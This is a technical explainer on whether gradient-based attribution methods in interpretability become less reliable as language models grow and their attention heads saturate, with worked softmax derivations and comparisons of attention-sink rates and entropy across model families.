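# Does gradient-based interpretability become less reliable as language models grow and their attention sharpens?

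## What do gradient attributions measure, and why might scale harm them?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it consists of attribution, which scores each input word or internal part of a network by how much it contributed to a particular output. Suppose a language model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and continues with "Spain". A researcher can test any one part of the model by changing it and running the model again, but a large model has billions of parts, too many to test this way. Researchers usually use gradient attribution instead. The gradient contains a slope for each part, which measures how fast the output changes as that part changes, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of these slopes.

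A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Researchers use it to predict the effect of a large change, but the prediction is accurate only as far as the output keeps changing in proportion. It may be less accurate in larger models because their attention may be sharper, their internal values may be concentrated in a few places, or several of their parts may do the same job.

### Inside a transformer

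Almost all large language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as the standard one behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds the outputs of an attention step and a feed-forward step to the vector it received, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues describe in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that parts of the model in different layers can affect one another only through this stream.

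An attention step moves information between positions. It contains many heads that work in parallel. At the current position a head computes a vector called the query; at that position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value, v. The attention score z for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights p:

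pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ, which another matrix maps back into the residual stream. The values therefore carry the information, and the queries and keys determine how much of it comes from each position.

The feed-forward step treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every component of the result through a fixed curved function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The components between the two matrices are the neurons. Before each attention or feed-forward step, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A final softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities,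 as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

If all of these operations were linear, gradients would exactly predict the effect of a change of any size. Many are linear, including the additions into the residual stream, the matrix multiplications, and the averaging of values for given attention weights. The errors come from the nonlinear operations, mainly the softmax, the product of queries with keys, the neurons' activation function and layer normalisation.

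One number, the attention entropy, captures how concentrated a head's attention is:

entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

If four positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms, which is the maximum for four positions. If one score is 4.57 higher than the others, the weights become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to about 0.17. Attention this concentrated is sharp. The maximum entropy for n positions is log n, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 6.93. Comparing entropy between two models therefore means little unless they process texts of the same length.

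### Patching one part at a time

The standard direct test of a part is activation patching, which uses a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs the Barcelona prompt with "City: Beijing, Country:", whose correct continuation is "China". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, the values that every part produced. The researcher then runs the model on the Barcelona prompt again, but gives one part, such as one head at the last position, the value it had for Beijing. This substitution can affect only what is downstream of that part.

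Write a for the part's original activation and a + δ for the substituted one, so that δ is the patch. Write M for the output metric, here the log-probability of "Spain". The true effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A large drop means that the head carried something that distinguishes the two cities. An effect near zero is ambiguous, because the pair of prompts only isolates what differs between them. The head may be idle, or it may do work that both prompts need equally, such as marking that the next word is a country. In the second case, its activation barely differs between the two runs, so δ is close to zero.

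The direction of the patch also matters. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda copies activations from the prompt with the right answer into the altered prompt, to find single activations that are enough to restore that answer. Kramár and colleagues copy in the opposite direction, which is closer to testing whether a component is necessary.

Each patch requires one forward pass, that is, one run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The model has about 2.6 million neurons, and each one counts as a separate node at each of the 1,024 positions. Testing every node would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs.

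### From patches to slopes

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the true effect with a straight-line estimate:

Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

The formula multiplies the slope of M with respect to each component of the activation by that component of the patch, then adds up the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every part of the model. One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives all the slopes. No more runs are needed, however many parts there are.

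Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers of 25 heads each. A 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position to patch. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes roughly as much as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold speedup. The speedup grows with model size, because larger models have more parts to patch but attribution patching still needs the same number of passes. The reliability of the estimate therefore matters most in the largest models, where checking it takes the most compute.

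The estimate goes wrong to the extent that M bends between a and a + δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error in powers of the patch:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀ(∇²M)δ + smaller terms

Here ∇²M is the matrix of second derivatives, and δᵀ(∇²M)δ is the curvature of the output along the patch. The remaining terms are smaller than the curvature term only while the patch is modest. Doubling the patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error. This fits Nanda's observation that the approximation was decent for "small" activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for "big" ones, such as a whole residual stream.

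Because attribution patching is a linear approximation, its estimates for the heads in a layer add up to its estimate for the whole layer, which makes them easy to work with. Linearity also means that each part's effect is estimated as if all other parts stayed fixed, so the method is poorly suited to finding out how several parts work together.

Both Nanda and Kramár et al. use the method as a filter, not a final test. They rank all parts by the size of the estimate, then patch the highest-ranked ones directly. If an unimportant part gets a high estimate (a false positive), patching it wastes one forward pass. But an important part with a low estimate (a false negative) is never patched, so the second stage can't correct the error.

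### Attributions to input words

Older gradient methods attribute the output to the input and leave the internal parts alone. With a linear model, practitioners multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Gradient times input carries that habit over to deep networks:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂M/∂xᵢ

For text, the xᵢ are the components of a token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Summing the attributions over these components gives one number per token. Apart from the sign, this is attribution patching with the input patched to zero.

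Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a single ReLU to show how gradient times input can fail. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns nothing to x, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This flatness is called saturation, and smooth functions can have nearly the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. The softmax in an attention head can saturate in a similar way when attention is very sharp.

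Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, for text often an embedding of zeros, and averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which correctly equals the change in output. In general, the attributions sum to M(x) − M(x′), a property called completeness.

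The same formula works for internal activations. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the gradient averaged along the path from a to a + δ, multiplied by δ, exactly equals the true patching effect Δ. But Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the network 20 to 300 times per attribution, and using a separate path for each internal part means repeating those evaluations for every part, which attribution patching was meant to avoid.

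Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input half of the total. With the baseline (1, 0), they give all of it to the second input. Both results are correct, because they measure the change from different baselines. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, so disagreement between methods is weak evidence that gradients have failed.

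### What counts as reliable

Better evidence requires a standard outside the method, and the literature uses several that do not always agree.

The most literal test is how closely the estimates agree with single-part patching. Zhang and Wang take the five parts with the largest true effect, average the absolute error of the estimates for them, and divide by the range of the true effects. If the true effects span 2 units and the estimates miss by 0.4 on average, the relative error is 20%.

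A researcher who only wants a short list of parts to study can tolerate errors in the estimated effect sizes as long as the ranking is right. Kramár and colleagues therefore test how well the estimates find the top-ranked parts. They patch parts in order of estimated effect, largest first, and count the forward passes needed to find the K parts with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking takes K passes. A single false negative, meaning a part with a large true effect that is ranked far down the list, can increase the count enormously, while overestimating every effect by a factor of three would not change it.

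Zhang and Wang's results for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) illustrate both standards. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the right name. Attribution patching had a relative error of about 18% on the top five parts and recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. But it ranked one head with a known role in the task 27th, although that head was seventh by true effect, because the gradient understated its effect more than fourfold. Whether the method was reliable here depends on whether the researcher needed that head.

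Both standards test parts one at a time. The remaining one, faithfulness under removal, deletes or keeps many at once. Its usual measures come from work on text classifiers by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that consist of selected words. Let M be the probability of the class that the model predicted, x the full text and r the selected words. Then

comprehensiveness = M(x) − M(x without r)

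sufficiency = M(x) − M(r alone)

A good selection of words has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words should greatly weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the words alone should support it. When a method gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results. On movie reviews, words chosen by simple gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.142, compared with 0.058 for random words, and a sufficiency of 0.112, compared with 0.330. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, gradients had a sufficiency of 0.472, hardly better than 0.487 for random words. Since the same method gave such different results on the two datasets, one faithfulness figure shouldn't be quoted for gradients in general.

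DeYoung and colleagues separate faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to people. In their tests, attention weights often matched human choices of evidence better than gradients did, while gradients mostly did better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. But removing words produces text unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the damage more than the importance of the missing words. Sarpong and Commey also cite a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that a method ranking highest on one faithfulness metric often ranks lowest on another.

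A selected set of internal parts is called a circuit, which Rai and colleagues define as a subgraph of the model responsible for a specific behaviour. Researchers test it much as they test a set of selected words, by disabling everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour persists, or disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### The links between size and error

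The claim that gradients become less reliable with scale bundles together several claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that attention heads in larger models have lower entropy, which can be measured by running a family of models on a fixed set of texts. Another is that, outside the softmax, a few neurons, vector components or tokens hold more of the total activation magnitude as models grow. Patches to those places would then be very large, and the leading error grows with the square of the patch's size. A third claim is that larger models contain more redundancy, with more parts that duplicate one another or compensate when one is missing. This can be tested by disabling a part and measuring how far the others make up for the loss.

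None of these is a claim about gradients. Sharp attention might be common in large models without making gradient attributions less reliable, if the heads in question hardly affect the output or if realistic patches do not move them off the plateau. Researchers would need to show the harm separately, ideally by comparing the error for heads with sharp and diffuse attention within one model, so that size stays constant.

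Redundancy can distort both the gradient estimate and the activation patching result used to check it. If two heads do the same work, patching one of them barely changes the output. If the gradient is also near zero, the two methods agree, but both understate a head that the model relies on. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth gives less weight to a component when later components compensate for the patch. More redundancy could therefore leave the first two measures of reliability unchanged, or even improve them, while faithfulness under joint removal gets worse.

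The last link is that the net error grows with model size, which does not follow even if all the other links hold, because size may also help gradients. If a larger model divides its work among more heads, each head contributes a smaller share of the residual stream, so each patch is a smaller disturbance, and Nanda found that the linear estimate works for small disturbances. But more layers also put more curved functions between a part and the output. Only a direct comparison of estimates with patches, on the same task at several sizes, can show which effect is larger. Zhang and Wang ran such comparisons on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, drawn from five families that differ in much besides size. Kramár and colleagues used only the Pythia family, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so their comparison isolates the effect of size better but covers a narrower range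 of models.

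## Why does a gradient miss a change in saturated attention?

When an attention head puts nearly all of its weight on one position, small changes in its scores barely move the weights, so the gradient of the output with respect to those scores is close to zero. A patch may still change the scores enough to move the weight to another position. Gradient attribution multiplies the size of the patch by the near-zero gradient, so it gives a low estimate for a query or key that may have a large effect.

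### Saturation before transformers

The problem predates attention. Sundararajan and colleagues used their ReLU example to show that plain gradients break a rule they called sensitivity. Under this rule, if an input differs from its baseline in only one feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested how badly the rule fails in LSTMs. These are recurrent networks, which read text one symbol at a time, and they control their memory with gates whose activation functions flatten out at both ends. Hao set the weights by hand, so the right explanation was known in advance. One network read a string of brackets and predicted, without error, which kind had to close next. The answer always depended on the last unclosed bracket, but plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated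 gradients all gave every symbol a score of zero, because the network's large weights had pushed the memory update onto the flat part of its activation function.

Another of Hao's networks checked strings for certain pairs of letters. It had a setting, u, that controlled how saturated it was without changing its classifications. For the string "accb", gradient times input gave non-zero scores at u = 4 but only zeros at u = 8. Integrated gradients gave non-zero scores even at u = 64.

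Integrated gradients works under saturation only if some of its sample points fall where the function is steep, which may be why it failed on the brackets. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in image classifiers. The output often rises mostly within a short stretch of the path from baseline to image, and gradients from the flat part of the path mostly add noise. The paper's method weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point. In one example, it drew 31 of its 50 samples from the first fifth of the path.

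### The slope through a softmax

In attention the function that goes flat is the softmax. Write gₖ = ∂M/∂pₖ for the slope of the output metric with respect to the weight on position k. It measures how much M would rise if the head drew slightly more from that position. Raising the score zⱼ raises the weight on position j and lowers all the others, because the weights still have to sum to one:

∂pⱼ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

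∂pₖ/∂zⱼ = −pⱼpₖ for every other position k

The chain rule multiplies each of these by the matching g and adds them up:

∂M/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ pⱼpₖgₖ

Since 1 − pⱼ is the sum of all the other weights, the two parts combine into

∂M/∂zⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) derives the slope in this form. Each term compares position j with one other position, k. Raising zⱼ moves weight from k to j, and M changes by the difference between what the two positions contribute. The product pⱼpₖ sets how much weight moves.

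In a sharp head all of these products are small. For the position that holds nearly all the weight, every other pₖ is close to zero, and for any other position pⱼ itself is. If the top position has weight 1 − ε, no score in the head can have a slope larger than ε times the biggest difference between any two g's. (The slope also vanishes when the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, but that is a matter of redundancy, and it can happen in diffuse attention too.)

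On the plateau, a tiny change in the scores produces almost no change in the weights, so the signal disappears when the backward pass goes from the weights to the scores. This can happen even when the g's are large, meaning that a tiny change in the weights would move the output. Edin and colleagues point out that this looks odd, because the scores determine the weights, so a tiny change in the scores ought to move the output too.

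The same formula also affects training. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning Less Is More* that once one key has most of the weight, the gradient that could raise the others is proportional to their weights, and so is small. If a head puts most of its weight on the wrong key early in training, later training may therefore have trouble correcting it.

### From one end of the sigmoid to the other

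A slope near zero matters only if the patch is large. The easiest case to calculate is a patch to a single key. For any given query, it changes one score and leaves the rest alone. The other positions keep their proportions to one another, so together they behave like one alternative position. Define the gap s as

s = zⱼ − log Σₖ≠ⱼ exp(zₖ)

With only two positions, this is just the difference between their scores. The weight on position j is then

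pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the weight. The slope peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The gap equals the log-odds of the weight, log(p/(1 − p)), so a patch that lowers the score by 10 also lowers the gap by 10. Kramár and colleagues use this to calculate the weights after a key patch without running the model again.

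Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the top position's score is 8 higher than the other's. The top position has an attention weight of 0.99966, and the slope of that weight with respect to the gap in scores is 0.000335. If patching a key changes the gap to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.880. The gradient predicts a change of −10 × 0.000335, or −0.0034, which is about 260 times too small. If the top position adds 3 to the logit of the right answer at full weight and the other position adds nothing, the patch lowers that logit by 2.64, but attribution patching estimates a drop of 0.01. A researcher who then patches only the highest-ranked parts would probably never test this key.

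The estimate is much better when the gradient is taken at the other end, where the gap is −2. The slope there is 0.105, so the gradient predicts a change of 1.05, while the true change is 0.880. The prediction is 19% too high and impossible, since the weight would end up above one, but the key would still rank roughly where it belongs.

Taking the gradient at the other end of the patch helps only if attention isn't saturated there. If the patch moves the gap from 8 to −8, the slope is 0.000335 at both ends, so the gradient at either end predicts that the attention weight will change by 0.0054, when it actually changes by 0.999. This happens when a head puts nearly all its attention on one name in the first prompt and on a different name in the second. Kramár and colleagues also find that the linear approximation is particularly poor when one or both endpoints are in a saturated region.

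The table compares these cases with two milder ones. Each estimate is the slope at the stated point times the size of the patch.

| Gap before and after the patch | True change in weight | Slope before the patch | Slope after the patch | Slope halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | −0.462 | −0.393 | −0.393 | −0.500 |
| 8 to 6 | −0.0021 | −0.0007 | −0.0049 | −0.0018 |
| 8 to −2 | −0.880 | −0.0034 | −1.05 | −0.452 |
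| 8 to −8 | −0.999 | −0.0054 | −0.0054 | −4.00 |

Sharp attention alone does no harm, as the patch from 8 to 6 shows. The head is as saturated as in the rows below, and the gradient estimates only a third of the change, but the missing 0.0015 of attention weight would hardly ever matter. A head that puts 99.9% of its weight on the first token in both prompts has almost no gradient and almost no effect, so the gradient is right. Attribution fails when the head is saturated and the patch moves its scores out of the flat part of the softmax.

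The smaller an attention weight is, the more its score must rise for the weight to reach one half. Because the gap is the log-odds of the weight, the required rise for a small weight α is about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 8 for a weight of 0.000335.

Saturation comes in degrees. A head with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 is already sharp, but its slope of 0.029 is still more than a tenth of the maximum. If a patch to the top key lowers that key's weight to 0.119, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.16, while the true drop is 0.85. An estimate five times too small may still get the key onto a shortlist, but one 260 times too small almost certainly won't.

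Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take gradients at the midpoint between the two states. When the whole state is patched, the error then grows with the cube of the patch size rather than its square, so the midpoint gradient is more accurate for small patches, as the first two rows of the table show. It does not solve the problem of saturation, however. Between 8 and −8, the midpoint is the steepest point on the curve, so the estimate is four times too large.

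Researchers choose where to take the gradient when they decide which prompt to run and which to copy activations from. Kramár and colleagues take it on the original prompt, so they risk missing queries and keys in heads that are sharp there. Zhang and Wang take it on the altered prompt, so they risk missing those in a different set of heads. Computing both gradients takes little extra compute. But in a full model, the two directions measure slightly different things, because everything outside the patched part also comes from a different prompt.

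### How far apart the scores must be

A head can be this saturated only if its scores are far apart. Zhu and colleagues state the minimum. If one of N positions has a weight of at least 1 − ε, then

max z − min z ≥ log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

The other N − 1 attention weights sum to at most ε, so at least one of them is no larger than ε/(N − 1). The top weight is therefore at least (N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε times as large as that one. The ratio of two softmax weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so taking logarithms gives the bound.

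To put 99% of the weight on one position, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least 4.6 when there are two positions, 11.5 when there are 1,024, and 18.4 when there are a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly shows that a relevant token keeps a fixed weight only if its score advantage over the irrelevant ones grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.

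A patch that lowers the top position's weight from 99% to 50% must reduce its score by 4.6, however long the text is, because the log-odds depend only on the weight. Raising a neglected position to 50% can take a much larger change. In a text of 1,024 tokens, if the neglected positions share the last 1% equally, each has a weight of about 0.00001, and its score must rise by 11.5. The gradient then predicts a gain of 0.0001 in weight, while the true gain is 0.5. In long texts, the worst underestimates can therefore fall on positions that the head ignores in one prompt and attends to in the other.

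There is also a limit from above. Before the division by the square root of the key's length, the spread of the scores cannot exceed

2 σ_Q σ_K ‖y‖ maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖

as *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves. Here σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, y is the vector at the current position, and the xᵢ are the vectors at the positions it can attend to. With the lower bound, this means that sharp attention needs large matrices or large inputs. Large matrices can also turn a modest difference between two prompts into a large difference in score. What pushes a head onto the plateau may thus also make patches big enough to take it off again.

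### Queries and keys, but not values

The argument so far applies to queries and keys, which affect the head's output through the scores. Values don't pass through this head's softmax. For fixed weights, the output is Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ, which is linear in the values, so the gradient of M with respect to vⱼ is pⱼ times its gradient with respect to the output. At a weight of 0.99966, the gradient reaches the top position's value almost undiminished. A value at a position with weight 0.0003 correctly gets a tiny gradient, because replacing it would change very little. Sharp attention therefore does not by itself distort the attributions of values, though errors can still arise after the head, including in the softmaxes of later heads.

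For neurons, Kramár and colleagues get around the flat parts of the activation function by patching each neuron's value after the function instead of before it. Activation patching gives the same result either way, but the output is closer to linear in the later value, so the gradient estimate improves. Similarly, their correction for queries and keys recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards.

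A patch to an input word, or to the residual stream, changes a later head's queries, keys and values together. If that head is saturated, the gradient includes the word's contribution to the information the head copies, but mostly leaves out the word's effect on where the head attends. In the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, for example, the second "John" is useful because it shows which name not to repeat. If the model uses it to steer a saturated later head's attention towards "Mary", a gradient method may assign the second "John" only a small attribution.

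Some methods deliberately ignore how the input affects the attention weights. TransformerLRP, for example, treats these weights as constants during the backward pass, and Edin and colleagues object that this discards potentially crucial information. Ordinary gradients also discard this information when a head is fully saturated, though not by design.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of a patch's effect passes through attention weights by repeating the patch with the weights in all later layers held at their unpatched values. Whatever part of the effect disappears must have gone through those weights. They applied this test to patches that a training procedure had optimised to have a large effect. At most of the places tested in six models of up to a billion parameters, the optimised patches changed the output more than copying the whole internal state did, and the extra effect came mostly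 through attention weights. No real pair of prompts would produce such patches, so we can infer little from them about how often saturation causes trouble. But the results show that changes in attention can carry large effects that an ordinary patch at the same place does not produce.

### False negatives in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues used the Barcelona and Beijing prompts to examine whether realistic patches leave the plateau in a trained model, Pythia-12B. They separately patched the query, key, value and output of each head at each position, then plotted each one's rank by true effect against its rank by attribution patching. Attribution patching produced many false negatives, especially among queries and keys.

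For each query and key, Kramár and colleagues also recorded the largest change that the patch caused in any attention weight. This change was considerable for many of the queries and keys that were false negatives. They take this as a sign of saturation, where the slope is flat on the original prompt but the patch moves the weights a long way.

The pattern alone is weaker evidence than it looks. A query or key can affect the output only by changing attention weights, so one with a large true effect has probably changed some weight noticeably, whether or not its head's attention was saturated to begin with.

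When they corrected for this by recomputing the softmax exactly, far fewer queries and keys were false negatives, so much of the error came from the softmax. They had also identified another cause of false negatives, in which a part's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Correcting for this cancellation helped much less in this case.

That doesn't show whether the heads were saturated or the patches moved them a long way along the sigmoid. If the gap starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the gradient can underestimate the change in weight by at most about a sixth, however large the patch. An error of that size would not push an important key far down the ranking. If the gradient severely underestimates a key, the gap must therefore have started on a flat part of the curve, unless something further downstream caused the error. Sorting the errors by how sharp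 each head was on the original prompt would test this directly, but the published plot shows only how much the weights changed.

The plot covers only one model and one pair of prompts, each about seven tokens long, but it suggests that saturation can hide important parts even in a short text. With seven positions, a head can put 99% of its weight on one of them when its highest and lowest scores differ by only 6.4.

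## Is attention sharper in larger models?

Larger models have sharper attention in several model families, but the trend is uneven, and much of the evidence comes from heads that contribute almost nothing to the output. Saturation misleads gradients only in sharp heads whose attention a realistic patch can change, and the published comparisons of model sizes don't count those heads separately.

### Heads that settle on the first token

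Many heads in a trained model put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which is often a special marker that the tokenizer adds. Researchers call such a position an attention sink because it receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to that head.

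Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, devised a simple way to count these heads. For each head, they average the attention weight on the first token over all positions in the text. The head counts as a sink if this average exceeds a threshold ε, and

sink rate = (heads whose average first-token weight exceeds ε) / (all heads)

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 170 prompts and a strict threshold of 0.8. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

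| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Sink rate | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 1,357 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 3,501 |

Most of the increase comes between 8B and 70B. The metric counts heads whose average attention weight on the first token is above 0.8, so a head at 0.81 counts as much as one at 0.999. The paper's introduction incorrectly describes the figure for 405B as the share of attention on the start marker. With 78% of heads above 0.8 and the rest below it, the share of attention on the first token could be between 63% and 96%.

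The number of non-sink heads can grow even as the sink rate rises. The 405B model has more than six times as many non-sink heads as the 8B model.

Barbero and colleagues had predicted stronger sinks in larger models. Each attention step blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors at those positions can become too similar to be useful, a problem they call over-mixing. To quantify it, they ask how much the final vector at position j changes when the input vector at position i changes slightly. They prove an upper bound of the form

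sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × Σ over paths (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L)

Here L is the number of layers and C is the most that any layer can amplify a change. A path is a chain of positions from i to j with one step per layer. The weight w of a step is the attention weight between its two positions, summed over heads, plus a small term when the step stays at the same position. More layers, more heads and longer texts raise the bound. Weight that a head puts on the first token is not available to other paths, so sinks can limit the mixing.

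An experiment on Google's Gemma 7B supports this account of what sinks do. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the model. The change affected the other positions much more when the text had no start marker.

The inference from this to model size is weaker. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that real sensitivity is higher, and a model could limit mixing in other ways, for example with smaller value vectors. The bound also treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the path through the softmax, which is where saturation affects gradients. The Llama figures fit the prediction, but they would also fit any other explanation based on something that grows with model size.

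### Why the threshold matters

Gu and colleagues found a much weaker trend when they compared model sizes within the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Larger models tended to have more attention sinks only in the Pythia family, and even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters had them.

However, their threshold was 0.3, which most heads in the Llama models exceed. On 64-token texts, the sink rate was 92.47% for Llama 2 7B, 91.69% for Llama 2 13B and 99.02% for Llama 3 8B. With over 90% of heads already counted as sinks, the rate can hardly rise further. Fewer than half of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were sinks at Barbero and colleagues' threshold, although that model is slightly later and the prompts were different.

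A weight of 0.3 isn't sharp attention either. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the first of 64 tokens and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 3.51, not far below the maximum of 4.16. With 0.8 on the first token instead, the entropy is 1.33. The lack of a trend in Llama 2 is therefore only weak evidence against an increase in strong sinks. The trend in Pythia deserves some consideration because its developers trained all sizes on the same data in the same order.

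Even a weight of 0.8 is too low to show saturation, because the slope p(1 − p) is still 0.16 there, nearly two-thirds of its maximum. If a patch lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.119, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.54, while the true drop is 0.68. An error of that size would rarely make the gradient method miss an important key. The slope falls below a tenth of its maximum only when the weight exceeds 0.974, so a sink rate with a threshold of 0.97 would be much more informative about gradients.

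The average can also hide saturation. A head with an average weight of 0.8 may have that weight at every position and so be hardly saturated anywhere. Or it may have a weight near one at four out of five positions and near zero at the rest, where it attends sharply to something else. The sink rate is the same in both cases.

### Entropy measured directly

Attention entropy falls when attention concentrates on any token, not only the first. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) reports average attention entropy for several model sizes in three families, using Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens about science, mathematics and medicine. It also reports the standard deviation of the attention weights, which is larger when attention is more uneven, for the layer where that standard deviation is highest.

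| Model | Mean attention entropy | Highest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.26 | 0.1400 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.05 | 0.1620 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.01 | 0.1635 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.54 | 0.1274 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.44 | 0.1316 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.10 | 0.1342 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.90 | 0.1465 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.69 | 0.1471 |

Attention entropy falls with model size in all three families, by 20% in Llama, 6% in Qwen2.5 and 37% in Pythia. The change in Llama is modest. Its entropy falls from 1.26 to 1.01, which is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 3.5 tokens narrowing to about 2.7.

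The steep fall in Pythia is the least trustworthy result. Ruscio and colleagues report that attention in the last layer of both larger models changes the token vectors by exactly zero. A working layer is unlikely to do that, so the zeros may come from a numerical fault. If faulty layers also entered the entropy average as zeros, they would pull it down. The standard deviation gives some reason to suspect this. It peaks in layers 8 and 9 of these models, far from the last layer, and barely rises between 6.9B and 12B, although the mean entropy falls by almost a quarter.

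One of the measurements for the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B is also exactly zero. The Llama figures have no such problem, but most of their decline occurs between the 1B and 3B models, and the 8B model is from an earlier release than the other two.

A comparison of two Qwen3 models suggests that the number of parameters may matter less than how a model arranges its heads. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which both have 28 layers of 16 heads, though the larger model's vectors are twice as wide. They measured each head's entropy at the last token of the prompt and divided it by the logarithm of the prompt's length to get a value between 0 and 1. Averaged over 11 tasks, the patterns across heads and layers were "strikingly similar" in the two models. Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, had a different pattern.

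If they are right, the higher sink rates in the larger Llama 3.1 models may come from their additional layers and heads. But Chen and colleagues compared the plots by eye, and the larger of their two models is less than three times the size of the smaller. They could easily have missed a decline of a few per cent across all heads, like the one in Qwen2.5.

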